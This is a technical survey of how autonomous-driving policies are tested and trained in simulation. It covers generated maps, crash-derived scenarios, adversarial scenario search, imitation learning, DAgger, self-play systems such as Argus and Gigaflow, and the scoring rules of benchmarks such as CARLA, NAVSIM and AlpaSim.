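Some simulated tracks are copies of real ones. The racing simulator Learn-to-Race, for example, models real circuits such as Thruxton in England. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) uses it to study a car that drives from its camera image and speed alone. Failure is easy to define on a track because the car fails when it leaves the drivable area, and the margin function is the distance to the edge. A circuit isolates car control at high speed, but it repeats the same few bends every lap and has no junctions.

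CARLA's towns have junctions, and researchers can train a policy in one town and test it in another, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did in 2017 with the first two. Later maps are much larger. Town 13, which the CARLA team sets aside for validation, covers about 100 square kilometres of housing, industry and countryside.

PGDrive, the fast open simulator from the previous section, generates its roads instead of using hand-built maps. Li and colleagues defined seven kinds of road block: straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection and four-way intersection. Each block has adjustable properties, such as length, curvature and number of lanes, and one or more sockets, short pieces of straight road where another block can attach. The program picks a block at random, draws its properties, rotates it until its socket lines up with a free one on the existing road, and checks whether it crosses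 any road already there. If it does, the program tries another block. After too many failed attempts, it removes the last block it placed and continues. The same random seed always produces the same map, so researchers can keep training and test roads apart by giving them different seeds.

Li and colleagues used this to measure how much variety a policy needs. They made seven training sets, ranging from one map to 1,000, and trained policies on each with two reinforcement learning methods. They tested all the policies on the same unseen maps and repeated the whole experiment five times. Policies trained on one map did well there but much worse on new roads. As the number of training maps grew, success on the unseen maps kept rising, crashes and departures from the road became rarer, and the gap between training and test results closed. The paper plots these results as curves without listing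 the values, so the exact size of the changes is less clear than their direction.

Several smaller experiments had similar results. Policies trained on 100 maps of three blocks each beat policies trained on 300 maps of one block each, although both groups had 300 blocks to learn from. Practising bends and roundabouts separately doesn't seem to teach a policy to drive through one straight after the other. Varying the traffic density in training between 0 and 0.4 vehicles per lane per 10 metres also helped, even in tests at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which no policy had trained on. In a version with obstacles on the road, policies trained on few maps had few crashes in training and many in testing. A method that adjusts the penalty for crashing during training roughly halved the crash cost on test roads, but policies trained this way on few maps still crashed more in testing than in training.

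These policies received 240 simulated laser distances, the car's own state, points along the route, and the positions of the four nearest vehicles, but no camera images. A camera-based policy has more to memorise, such as the texture of a particular wall, so it may need more than 1,000 maps or at least more varied scenery. The test roads were also built from the same seven blocks as the training roads, so the experiment shows that a policy can learn to handle new arrangements of familiar blocks, which is easier than handling an unfamiliar type of junction.

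### From a crash record to a dataset

Designers often base scenarios on official crash statistics. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, sorts crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. *DeepAccident* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses these categories to design 12 types of junction crash in CARLA. The types cover six pairs of conflicting paths, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic, each with and without traffic lights.

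The category doesn't specify the cars' speeds or starting positions, so the program picks starting positions, destinations and top speeds at random, and finds the point where the two planned paths cross. For example, if the turning car starts 40 metres from that point and drives at 8 m/s, it arrives after five seconds. If the oncoming car drives at 12 m/s, the program moves its start to 60 metres away so that the two arrive together. The program then places another car behind each one and varies the weather, time of day and surrounding traffic.

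Both cars can still brake for traffic under simple rules, so they collide at different angles or sometimes miss each other. The run stops at a collision, when the main car finishes its route, or after ten seconds. Wang and colleagues also kept unplanned crashes, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Cameras and laser scanners on the four cars and at the roadside recorded 57,000 moments from five viewpoints, which gives 285,000 labelled samples.

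DeepAccident takes only its crash categories from real crashes. The program sets the speeds, distances and angles, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often a given crash happens on a real road or how hard it is to avoid. Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, trained safety filters on DeepAccident and had to mark the collision times by hand. *Investigating Traffic Accident Detection Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites the criticism that the dataset mixes crashes involving the recording car with crashes between other vehicles. A filter trained on both without distinguishing them may treat a crash between other vehicles as a failure of the car it controls.

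Yang and Sibai also found no public copy of the code that generated the crashes in DeepAccident. Without that code, most researchers have only recordings of the scenarios, so they can't put a new policy in the turning car and rerun the same event.

### Turning recorded drives into scenarios

Recorded drives have real speeds and distances between cars, but their formats differ between companies. Li and colleagues built ScenarioNet to convert them into a single format. Each converted drive contains the map, the road users, the traffic lights, and general information such as the time between frames. Every road user has a list of positions, headings and speeds, and a flag that marks when the data include it. The simulator removes the road user at all other times, so a cyclist can vanish from the simulated road when the recording car loses sight of them behind a bus.

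Researchers then filter the collection, for example by keeping only drives in which the car moved more than ten metres among more than 200 road users. Another tool discards files that the simulator can't load, and a third splits the rest into training and test sets that don't overlap. In MetaDrive, researchers can either use log replay or have the other vehicles follow their recorded paths while adjusting their speed to whatever is ahead. The second option prevents the odd rear-end collisions that occur in log replay.

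Most recorded driving is uneventful, so useful test scenarios have to be picked out of it. *Centaur* (2025) created the navsafe benchmark by searching recorded frames for situations that matched NHTSA's crash categories and having people check the matches. Bao, Ruan and colleagues released a separate benchmark, NavSafe-∞, in 2026. According to *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), it has 280 scenarios from real driving logs, each built around one safety-relevant event, in 28 categories.

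According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), a NavSafe-∞ run starts with the simulator replaying the recording for two seconds. The policy then drives until it completes the task, fails or runs out of time. The other traffic reacts to the car to some extent. To make the comparison fair, every policy gets the same random seeds, chosen in advance, and validity checks decide which runs count. Each category has only ten scenarios on average, so a policy that fails three in one category and five in another may have had bad luck in the second. Running the same scenarios with more seeds would show how much the results vary, but it wouldn't increase the number of scenarios.

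### Scripted events on short routes

In a scripted scenario, a program starts an event, such as another car merging from a slip road, when the tested car reaches a certain point. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 44 types of scripted event in CARLA. It has five test routes for each type, 220 in total, with an average length of about 150 metres. It also groups results by skill: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

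Earlier CARLA tests used much longer routes. *AdaWM* (2025) contrasts Bench2Drive with an official CARLA test whose routes run for 7 to 10 kilometres and are hard to finish without an error. When a route contains dozens of events, testers learn little from a low score about which ones the policy can't handle. Using one event per route solves this, but testers lose information about what happens after a mistake, such as whether a policy that has swerved round an obstacle is ready for the next junction. CARLA longest6 v2 is between the two, with 36 routes that average one to two kilometres and contain 5 to 21 dangerous events each (*CLEAR*, 2026).

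Even the way a map stores its lanes can affect a result. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) adapted planners that read the true state and had mostly been developed on recorded city drives, where 5.0% of lanes are longer than 100 metres. In Bench2Drive, 22.3% are. Many of these planners describe each lane with a fixed number of points, so a long lane leaves few points near the car. Cutting the lanes to the area around the car, without changing the road itself, raised one planner's score from 37.80 to 58.78 out of 100.

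### Searching for failures

A script can only contain dangers that its writer thought of. An adversarial search looks for others by optimising the scenario. The program describes the scenario with a few numbers, such as when another car cuts in, how far ahead and at what speed. It runs the policy, records how close the cars came, changes the numbers, and keeps the changes that bring the cars closer together. After many rounds it may find a cut-in that the policy handles badly. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe constructing such failures as one of the central tasks in refining a policy with reinforcement learning, because a policy learns little from runs that go well.

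Wang and colleagues describe two such methods in DeepAccident. AdvSim picks the hostile vehicles in advance and searches over their accelerations and steering, using a bicycle model to keep the movements physically possible. STRIVE uses a network trained to compress traffic movements into a short list of numbers. It adjusts those numbers, which keeps the traffic closer to the network's training data. STRIVE took six to seven minutes to generate an eight-second scenario with ten road users, while AdvSim took up to several hours. Both methods could still produce implausible traffic that had to be filtered out. Partly for these reasons, Wang and colleagues chose hand-written rules for DeepAccident.

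Critics object that a search rewarded for crashes will find crashes that no driver could avoid. Suppose a car cuts in five metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower. If the tested car brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by 7.1 metres before the speeds match, so the cars collide even if it reacts instantly. With a gap of ten metres, it has 0.29 seconds to react. With 15 metres, it has 0.79 seconds, and a crash gives some evidence about the policy. A search that only minimises distance will favour the five-metre case.

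Designers can rule out impossible scenarios by checking that some driver can complete them. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) wrote a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's true state, and they offer it as a test for new scenarios. It succeeded on 95.3% of the unusual routes in their benchmark, so impossible situations can't explain most of the learned policies' failures there. *CriticalScenes* (2026) creates scenarios by taking an ordinary recording and putting another road user on a collision course. For each scenario, it also supplies a manoeuvre that avoids the crash.

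Testing a scenario with a rule-based driver that reads the simulator's true state works well for identifying physically unavoidable crashes, but less well when the hazard is hidden. Such a driver knows about a child behind a parked van and can brake before the child is visible. Its success shows that the car could have avoided the crash, but a policy with only a camera may not have had enough information to do so. A stricter check would give the rule-based driver only the objects that the camera can see. Even if that driver fails, the crash may have been avoidable with a camera alone, since a better driver might have slowed down earlier because the van blocked the view.

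Unavoidable crashes are useful training examples for learned safety filters, but testers should label and score them separately. Otherwise, they lower every policy's result without showing which policy is better.

### Choosing starts, weather and unseen maps

Testers should start from the system's operational design domain when choosing conditions. If a system is meant for two-lane roads at up to 50 km/h in daylight, dry or wet, they need ordinary cases within those limits, cases at the limits (such as 50 km/h in heavy rain), and a few just beyond them to see how the system fails. Bench2Drive's training data cover 44 event types, 23 kinds of weather and 12 towns. That makes 12,144 combinations, although not every event fits every town, and the benchmark's 220 test routes can cover fewer than 2% of them. Testers therefore have to decide which conditions are likely to interact, such as low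 sun and a pedestrian crossing, and test those together.

*ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated vehicle a new camera arrangement and slightly different handling at the start of each training run, so the policy can't rely on the characteristics of one car.

A scenario's starting state can reveal the correct action to the policy. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) found this in NAVSIM, a benchmark that shows a policy one recorded moment and scores its plan for the next four seconds. If the human driver was already braking for a red light, the policy's input includes that deceleration, and the policy can score well by continuing to brake. Bench2Drive avoids this by starting every car from a standstill. NavSafe-∞ gives the policy control of a moving car after two seconds of human driving, so its starting states may contain similar hints, but the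 policy then has to drive by itself for longer than NAVSIM's four seconds.

The usual way to stop policies from relying on memorised roads is to keep test maps out of training, but some benchmarks don't do this. Bench2Drive, for example, allows policies to train on the same towns it uses for testing. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) compares this to a robotaxi that operates only in an area it already knows. Holding out an entire simulator is stricter. Yin and colleagues tested their policy in three simulators it had not trained in, including NavSafe-∞. Even then, two simulators can be based on some of the same real roads. Gao and colleagues kept NAVSIM and Odyssey out of Lao Siji's training but report that their training logs overlap with both.

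A new map also changes many things at once, so a lower score there is hard to explain. Gerstenecker and colleagues solve this with pairs of routes in Town 13. The routes in each pair have the same road, traffic and starting point, but one includes something unusual, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven learned policies, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the unusual routes. One policy that reads the simulator's true state went from a perfect score to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones from a roadworks site and left the large warning sign in place. The policy received the exact position of the sign blocking its lane, but it had learned to change lanes for cones.

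### A policy that has memorised its only circuit

A policy that has trained on a single circuit and laps it perfectly may have learned to follow the edges of the road or to turn left at a red billboard. More laps or a new starting position won't show which, because the billboard is still there. A change of weather might confuse the policy, but if it trained in rain and fog, it will recognise the billboard in those conditions too.

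Mirroring the circuit is a better test of whether a policy follows the road. Every bend keeps its radius, width and camber, so the speed limits stay the same while the views change. A policy could still do worse on the mirrored circuit because it has had more practice at right-hand bends than left-hand ones. The most direct test is to keep the scenery in place and move the road, so that the track bends right at the red billboard where it used to bend left. A policy that follows the road will turn right there.

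None of these tests shows whether the policy would react to another car. Löwens and colleagues illustrated this problem by replacing a camera-based policy's current images with stored features from earlier drives past the same place. The modified policy still received its position and speed, but it had no information about current traffic. On NAVSIM it scored 91.1, against 93.7 for the version with working cameras. On Bench2Drive it scored 34.7 against 61.0, and it completed only 21 of the 220 routes without a violation. In another simulator's safety tests, where the researchers had inserted extra road users, it scored 28.1 against 53.8.

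Löwens and colleagues also checked whether the ordinary camera-based version had memorised its test locations. They removed Pittsburgh from its NAVSIM training data and tested it there, then did the same with two CARLA towns. Its scores didn't fall in either case. Holding out a city can therefore rule out memorised locations, but a policy may still nearly master the benchmark without seeing the traffic. Testers need unfamiliar roads to check that a policy can handle new layouts, and they also need to put road users in unexpected places to check that it responds to them.

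Whether memorising a circuit is a fault depends on what the policy is for. A shuttle whose operational design domain is a single loop could reasonably memorise it, as racing drivers do, provided that it still stops for a person on the track. It needs to be tested with unexpected pedestrians, but not on the mirrored circuit. If the developers claim that the policy can drive on roads in general, perfect laps of one circuit are almost no evidence for that claim.

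## How driving policies are trained on simulated images

A driving policy can learn by copying a driver or by trial and error. Engineers use four main methods, often in combination, and each needs something different from the simulator.

### Imitating recorded drivers

Imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning, works from recordings of people driving:

1. A car records its camera images and speed while a person drives.
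2. For each recorded moment i, the network receives the image o_i and predicts a command or a path, π(o_i).
3. A loss function measures how far this prediction is from what the person did, y_i.
4. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all N moments, (1/N) · Σ loss(y_i, π(o_i)).

This method doesn't need a simulator, because the recordings contain both the camera images and the path the human drove. A simulator's only contribution is to add views the driver never had, such as the same street from half a metre to the side. Without such views, the policy tends to drift when it is run in closed loop. The loss is also a crude measure of driving quality. Yang and colleagues point out that two paths can be equally far from the human's even though one is smooth and the other includes needless hard braking.

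### Imitating a privileged teacher

The driver to copy can also be a program that reads the simulator's true state:

1. Engineers write a privileged driver, the teacher, or train one by trial and error.
2. The teacher drives in the simulator, which saves the camera image and the teacher's command at every step.
3. A camera-based network, the student, learns to predict the command from the image.
4. The student then drives without the teacher.

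Training a driving policy on simulated images requires the simulator to supply the true state and an image from the same instant. Engineers can then render as many labelled images as their computing budget allows. Yin and colleagues trace the approach to the 2019 paper *Learning by Cheating*.

The teacher's extra knowledge can also produce labels that the student can't predict from its images. If the teacher brakes for a child hidden behind a parked van, the student gets a picture of a van labeled "brake". Another picture of a van, with no child behind it, is labeled "keep going". The student can't distinguish the two pictures, so it learns some compromise between the labels.

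### Labelling the student's own mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed to deal with drift:

1. The student learns from an expert's driving, as in ordinary imitation.
2. The student drives, including into positions where the expert would never have been.
3. For each state the student reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there.
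4. The training program adds these examples to the old ones and retrains the student on all of them.
5. The cycle repeats with the new student.

If the policy being trained runs 1.2 metres wide in a bend, DAgger adds the camera image from that position to the training data, labelled with the steering that brings the car back on course. In the original racing-game experiment, a person supplied these labels. A program with access to the simulator's internal state can label far more situations than a person can.

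### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning replaces the expert's answers with a score:

1. The policy drives, choosing its actions with some randomness.
2. The simulator computes a reward r after each step, for example a positive one for progress and a negative one for a collision.
3. The training program adds up the rewards that followed each action, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight.
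4. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the others less likely.
5. The updated policy drives again.

Most of the projects below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The simulator has to detect every event the reward depends on, and it has to be fast, because training this way can take billions of steps.

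The reward determines how much risk the policy learns to take. In Argus, the system that Yin and colleagues trained, a car gains 1 point for each waypoint on its route. At the strictest setting, it loses 3 points for a collision, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. A collision at 50 km/h therefore deducts 4.4 points, slightly more than the car gains from four waypoints.

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the road users, or at least all the vehicles. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. The best-known example is Gigaflow, a 2025 system whose policy received the simulator's true state. It drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). That paper followed Gigaflow's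 approach with an open simulator and several changes to the training, but its policies did not drive as well.

A policy that practises only against itself may also learn driving conventions that people don't follow. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies can be unpredictable to human drivers, and adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. Gigaflow and Argus also make pedestrians move unrealistically, because both use the equations of a small vehicle, so a simulated pedestrian can't step sideways off a kerb. *SHRED* (2026) gives vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics and rewards.

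### Lao Siji: one GPU-hour on top of a production system

Gao and colleagues started with openpilot, which keeps a car in its lane and follows the vehicle in front on real roads but can't turn at junctions. They froze its 353-million-parameter vision encoder and added a small module that feeds in the route and the car's own motion. They trained only this module and the planning layers, about 5% of the parameters.

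Gao and colleagues trained the first version of the policy on human recordings alone, then ran five rounds of DAgger in reconstructed scenes. In each round, the current policy drove through the training scenes, and they kept the states it reached before its first serious error. They then retrained from openpilot's original weights on everything collected so far.

The teacher in most rounds was a short program that read the map. It took the centre line of the route, shifted it by up to half a metre to match where the human had driven, and drew a smooth curve from the car's current position back to that line. The curve took the shortest of 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds that kept sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². If the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, the program returned no curve. Two rounds had no teacher and instead used a penalty whenever the planned path left less than 0.3 metres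 between the car's body and a road edge or another road user.

Neither kind of training could teach the car to slow down, because the teacher never moved a planned position backwards along the path, and the penalty could bend the path but not shorten it. Gao and colleagues relied on openpilot's existing estimate of the vehicle in front and the hand-written speed cap to control speed.

The final training run took about one GPU-hour, and the whole chain of driving and retraining took about 36 GPU-hours. The policy came third in the 2026 AlpaSim challenge. Gao and colleagues also compared policies on a separate set of 433 scenes, where a policy scored zero if its car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least 4 metres sideways from its route. The original openpilot scored zero in 247 scenes, the version trained only on human recordings in 91, and the final policy in about 35.

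They then removed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on the average score (0.907 out of 1) |
|---|---|
| No speed limit behind lead vehicles | −0.150 |
| No examples with a corrected path | −0.117 |
| No human recordings seen from shifted positions | −0.063 |
| No memory of the route while driving | −0.042 |
| No examples with only the clearance penalty | −0.008, within the noise |

Without the limit behind lead vehicles, the number of scenes with a zero score rose from about 35 to 103, and at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76. These runs also left out two minor rules written for the challenge, but removing those alone lowered the score by only 0.007. No change to the training affected front collisions as much, and they stayed between 12 and 18. The car learned to steer through DAgger but relied on the limit, which existed before the project, to avoid running into other vehicles.

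The clearance penalty made no measurable difference once the teacher supplied paths, but in earlier versions without a teacher it raised the score by 0.111. More human data did not always help. Directly copying the human drives from the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Longer training on human recordings gave the smallest open-loop error among the comparable versions but also added the most at-fault failures.

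The remaining front collisions suggest that training may have made the car too quick to move forward. In 31 of the 35 collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. The teacher sped the car up when it lagged and the way was clear, partly because the benchmark penalises slow driving. Gao and colleagues suspect that this rule and a minimum target speed are responsible, but didn't test them separately. They also didn't test whether a policy could learn to brake from closed-loop practice.

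### Argus: learning to drive first and to see later

Yin and colleagues separated learning to drive from learning to see. Their policy first learned by self-play from flat-coloured raster views of 96 by 54 pixels, drawn from the positions of the car's cameras. Buildings were plain black and served only to block the view. Shortly before, *Pictura* (2026) had shown that large-scale self-play could work from rendered camera views instead of the true state.

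The training covered 12 maps with up to 300 road users at a time. It totaled 60 billion steps of 0.3 seconds each, or 5 million hours of driving, and took about eight hours on 260 GPUs. Each road user received its own mix of rewards, so some cars drove cautiously and others did little to avoid collisions.

After self-play, the policy scored 61.1 out of 100 on AlpaSim's 20-second scenes while still using raster views as input. A short further stage of training in recorded traffic raised this to 89.3. About two thirds of the gain came from scenes in which cars under log replay had hit the earlier, slower policy from behind. Such collisions occurred in 147 of the 441 scenes before this stage and in 13 after it. Some of this training was useful because the recordings included motorway speeds that self-play had lacked. But much of it taught the policy to keep clear of cars that can't brake, which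 helps it in the test rather than on real roads.

Yin and colleagues then trained an extra output that plans a path, using a form of DAgger in which the existing policy was the teacher. After that they froze the driving part and taught the system to read camera images:

1. The raster policy drove through reconstructed scenes, and the simulator saved realistic camera views along the way.
2. For each view, the simulator drew a raster twin, a flat-coloured picture of the same moment from nearly the same camera positions.
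3. The frozen raster policy turned the twin into a latent state, a choice of action and an estimate of future reward.
4. A new encoder, built on the pretrained image network DINOv3, learned to produce the same three results from the realistic view.

The camera policy scored 80.1 when trained on 2.2 hours of these views and 84.2 when trained on 25 hours. The best camera-based policy it was compared with scored 78.4 after training on 1,800 hours of human driving. Matching the latent state mattered most, and the score fell by about 16 points without it.

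### Gigapixel's privileged teacher

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, also trained a driving policy on unrealistic images, using a simulator called Gigapixel that draws road users as boxes. They judged that training a large network from images with reinforcement learning would take too much compute, so they first trained a small teacher by self-play on exact positions and speeds for 25 billion steps. They then used DAgger to train a camera-based student for 150 million steps.

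The student drove every vehicle in the scene, while pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements. To label a state, the program copied the simulation at that instant, let the teacher drive the copy for four seconds, and used the teacher's path as the student's target. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images, not counting the teacher's training.

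Rowe and colleagues trained the student in three ways, adapted each version to real camera images, and tested it in HUGSIM's reconstructed scenes. Plain imitation of the teacher scored 18.6, DAgger with the student driving one car scored 30.1, and DAgger with the student driving every car scored 33.2. Most of the gain therefore came from labelling the student's own mistakes, and less came from self-play.

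To adapt the student, they paired real images with box-world drawings of the same moments and retrained only its image-processing part. As in Argus, this part had to reproduce the features that the frozen planning part already used. Without that requirement, the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

Yin and colleagues argue that a teacher with exact positions and speeds makes this step harder. They trained a second policy on such data, and in simulation it scored 90.9, slightly above their raster policy's 88.8. When they aligned both to camera images, the raster policy kept 95% of its score and the second policy only 66%. This is good evidence against going straight from exact data to camera images, but weaker evidence against Gigapixel, whose student trains on drawn images in between. The two policies also had different network designs, which may explain part of the gap.

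### Do the training images need to look real?

The earlier answer to unrealistic images was domain randomisation. Engineers randomly changed the textures, colours and lighting during training, so that the network couldn't rely on any of them and a real street would be one more variation. In 2021 Wang and colleagues wrote that policies trained on synthetic images typically needed either this or style transfer, which repaints the images to look more real. They avoided both by using reinforcement learning on views made from real footage, though they still randomly changed the brightness and contrast of the images and the colour of the other car, which is a mild form of domain randomisation. In 63 trials on a real car, which had to pass a parked or moving vehicle, the safety driver intervened three times.

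Argus still varies the handling of the cars and the positions of their cameras, but not the textures. The case for leaving out realistic images during most of the training rests on four premises:

1. Driving depends mostly on where the road, lanes, road users and traffic lights are.
2. A flat-coloured view from the car's cameras shows all of this, including which objects hide others.
3. A pretrained encoder can extract the same information from a real image.
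4. A driving network that receives the same features will drive the same way.

The fourth premise is almost trivially true, because a frozen network gives the same output for the same input. In practice the features match only roughly, but the 95% that Argus kept suggests that a rough match is usually enough.

There is also decent evidence that an encoder can recover the layout of a scene. A few hours of paired views were enough, and encoders with about 5.5 million parameters still scored at least 80. The match is worst at the edge of the road. The camera version of Argus left the road in 23 of the 441 scenes, compared with 3 for the raster version. Many of these failures happened where the recorded car had passed close to the kerb, and one happened in snow. The raster view draws the kerb from the map, so it is always clear, but in a camera image the kerb may blend into the grey road or be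 covered by snow. Yin and colleagues used reconstructed views for both the alignment and the tests, and they say that testing on images from deployed cameras still needs to be done.

The weakest premise is that layout is most of what matters, because a road's appearance sometimes reveals a hazard, such as snow. Every car in Argus's self-play can brake at 5 m/s², which stops it from 50 km/h in about 19 metres. On packed snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it would need about 49 metres. The policy never had a reason to slow down for a white road, and its encoder learned to match drawings that don't show snow. Domain randomisation has the same drawback if it changes the textures but not the grip, because the network learns to ignore how the road looks.

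Argus processes one frame at a time, and Yin and colleagues mention no brake lights on its flat-coloured vehicles. With a 70-degree lens, a car 20 metres ahead is about six pixels wide in the raster view. If it brakes at 6 m/s² for half a second, it gets 0.75 metres closer and grows by a quarter of a pixel. A human driver would already have reacted to the brake lights. The real car's camera is much sharper, but the encoder learns to reproduce features computed from the coarse view.

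Argus's rasters include traffic lights, but the reconstructed scenes lacked the lights' colours, so the raster twins showed them unlit. The alignment therefore gave the encoder no examples of how to tell red from green. AlpaSim's score wouldn't reveal this problem because it ignores traffic lights, as Gao and colleagues note.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. Engineers could draw brake lights as red patches and link the colour of the road to its grip, so that a policy learns to slow down on white roads. Debris is harder. Rowe and colleagues list it among the things their box world can't represent, along with unusual obstacles, weather and lighting. A box can stand in for a mattress on the motorway, but a cardboard carton, which is safe to hit, would get the same box as a dangerous concrete block of the same size.

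## How simulated driving is scored

Testers score a simulated drive by counting events such as collisions and measuring how far the car got. Most benchmarks then combine these figures into a single number, but their methods differ so much that a policy near the top of one benchmark can do badly on another.

### The basic measures

The collision rate is the number of collisions per drive or per unit of distance. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car covers. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit something if everyone kept their current speed and direction. For example, a car that is 10 metres behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time to collision of two seconds. This measure does not detect tailgating, because two cars driving 10 metres apart at the same speed on a motorway would never meet.

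CARLA's driving score is route completion multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but runs one red light scores 70 out of 100. The success rate is stricter because it counts only routes the car finishes in time and without a violation.

The driving score depends heavily on route length because the penalties multiply. Suppose a policy hits one vehicle per kilometre but always finishes the route. On a 10-kilometre route, ten collisions reduce its score to 0.6 out of 100. On Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, the same policy would hit a vehicle about 15% of the time and average 94.

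In June 2026, AlignDrive led the Bench2Drive leaderboard of Jia and colleagues with a driving score of 89.07, followed by BridgeDrive with 86.87 and HiP-AD with 86.77. Yang and colleagues list a slightly higher published score of 89.72 for TakeVLA, but TakeVLA fails on more than a quarter of the routes, with a success rate of 73.73%. Driving score and success rate can also rank policies differently. MAPLE has a higher driving score than Drive My Way (88.30 against 82.72) but a slightly lower success rate (70.50% against 71.56%).

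### NAVSIM's composite scores

To score a policy's four-second plan, NAVSIM has a simple controller drive a simulated car along it, with the other road users in log replay. The benchmark's paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), combines five results into the PDM score, or PDMS:

- PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 · EP + 5 · TTC + 2 · C) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms as follows:

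- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if every corner of the car stays on drivable ground, and 0 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with what a rule-based planner that reads the true state could safely achieve.
- TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.9 seconds, and 0 otherwise.
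- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

The car is at fault if it hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a side collision while it is in a junction or straddling two lanes. It isn't at fault if a moving vehicle hits it from behind.

A car that makes 80% of the possible progress and drives safely and smoothly scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92. If it gets too close to another vehicle, the TTC term becomes 0 and the score falls to 0.5. If it also clips a cone, the score halves to 0.25. If it hits a pedestrian, the score is 0.

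Human drivers average 94.8 out of 100, losing points because they make only 87.5% of the progress that the rule-based planner estimates is possible. A policy can beat the human score by driving a little more assertively. Yang and colleagues list one policy, EvaDrive, at 94.9. They warn that the leading scores are now too close together to separate real progress from random variation. In the *NAVSIM* paper, training the same network three times with different random seeds produced scores from 83.3 to 84.4.

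The second version of the benchmark uses an extended score, EPDMS, which adds two multipliers, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and two weighted terms, for keeping to the lane and for further aspects of comfort. Dauner and colleagues had left traffic lights out of the first score because faulty labels often made it look as if the human driver had run a red light. According to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), EPDMS deals with false penalties by cancelling a penalty whenever the human committed the same violation. However, this also removes the penalty when a policy copies a real human mistake.

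### How much feedback each test includes

The tests differ in how much information the policy receives about the results of its actions, and in whether other road users respond to those actions.

| Test | What the policy sees after its first plan | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop error | The next recorded image, whatever it planned | Recorded |
| NAVSIM, first version | Nothing for four seconds | Recorded |
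| NAVSIM, two-stage version | One more moment, rendered in advance near the end of its plan | React |
| AlpaSim | New images from the car's actual position every 0.1 seconds | Recorded |
| Bench2Drive | New images from the car's actual position at every step | React |

Open-loop error is usually the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. It can be low even if the policy ignores the road. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, involve simple straight driving. A small network called AD-MLP achieved some of the lowest errors there using only the car's own motion, without camera input. On Bench2Drive, however, its driving score is 18.05, the lowest on the leaderboard.

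The two-stage version tests whether a policy can continue from a position it has reached itself. OpenDriveLab (2025), which hosts the NAVSIM challenge, says it adds reactive traffic and synthetic views. Rendering a new view for every possible plan would be slow, so the benchmark supplies several follow-up views in advance, each from a slightly different position. The policy plans again from each one, and views closer to the end of its first plan count for more. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weight of a view at distance d from that endpoint as exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1 m², normalized so that the weights sum to 1.

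If two follow-up views lie 0.3 and 0.6 metres from the end of the first plan, their weights are 79% and 21%. A policy that scores 0.9 from the nearer view and 0.4 from the farther one gets a second-stage score of 0.80. The benchmark multiplies this by the first-stage score, so if the policy also scored 0.9 in the first stage, it ends up with 0.72.

The two-stage test is much harder than a test of a single plan. Yang and colleagues list EponaV2 at 88.9 on EPDMS and 52.0 on navhard, a set of difficult scenes that uses both stages. SpanVLA drops from 86.4 to 40.1. The navhard scenes themselves are also harder, so the second stage explains only part of these drops.

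### The AlpaSim rule

In AlpaSim, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres sideways from its route. Otherwise the score is

- min(p / 0.8, 1)

where p is the car's progress as a share of the human's progress in the recording. Suppose the human drove 250 metres in 20 seconds. Three policies drive the same scene:

- The first drives 210 metres without an incident. Its progress is p = 0.84, so it scores 1.
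- The second drives 120 metres and then stops for no reason. Its progress is p = 0.48, so it scores 0.6.
- The third drives 240 metres and then scrapes a parked car. It scores 0.

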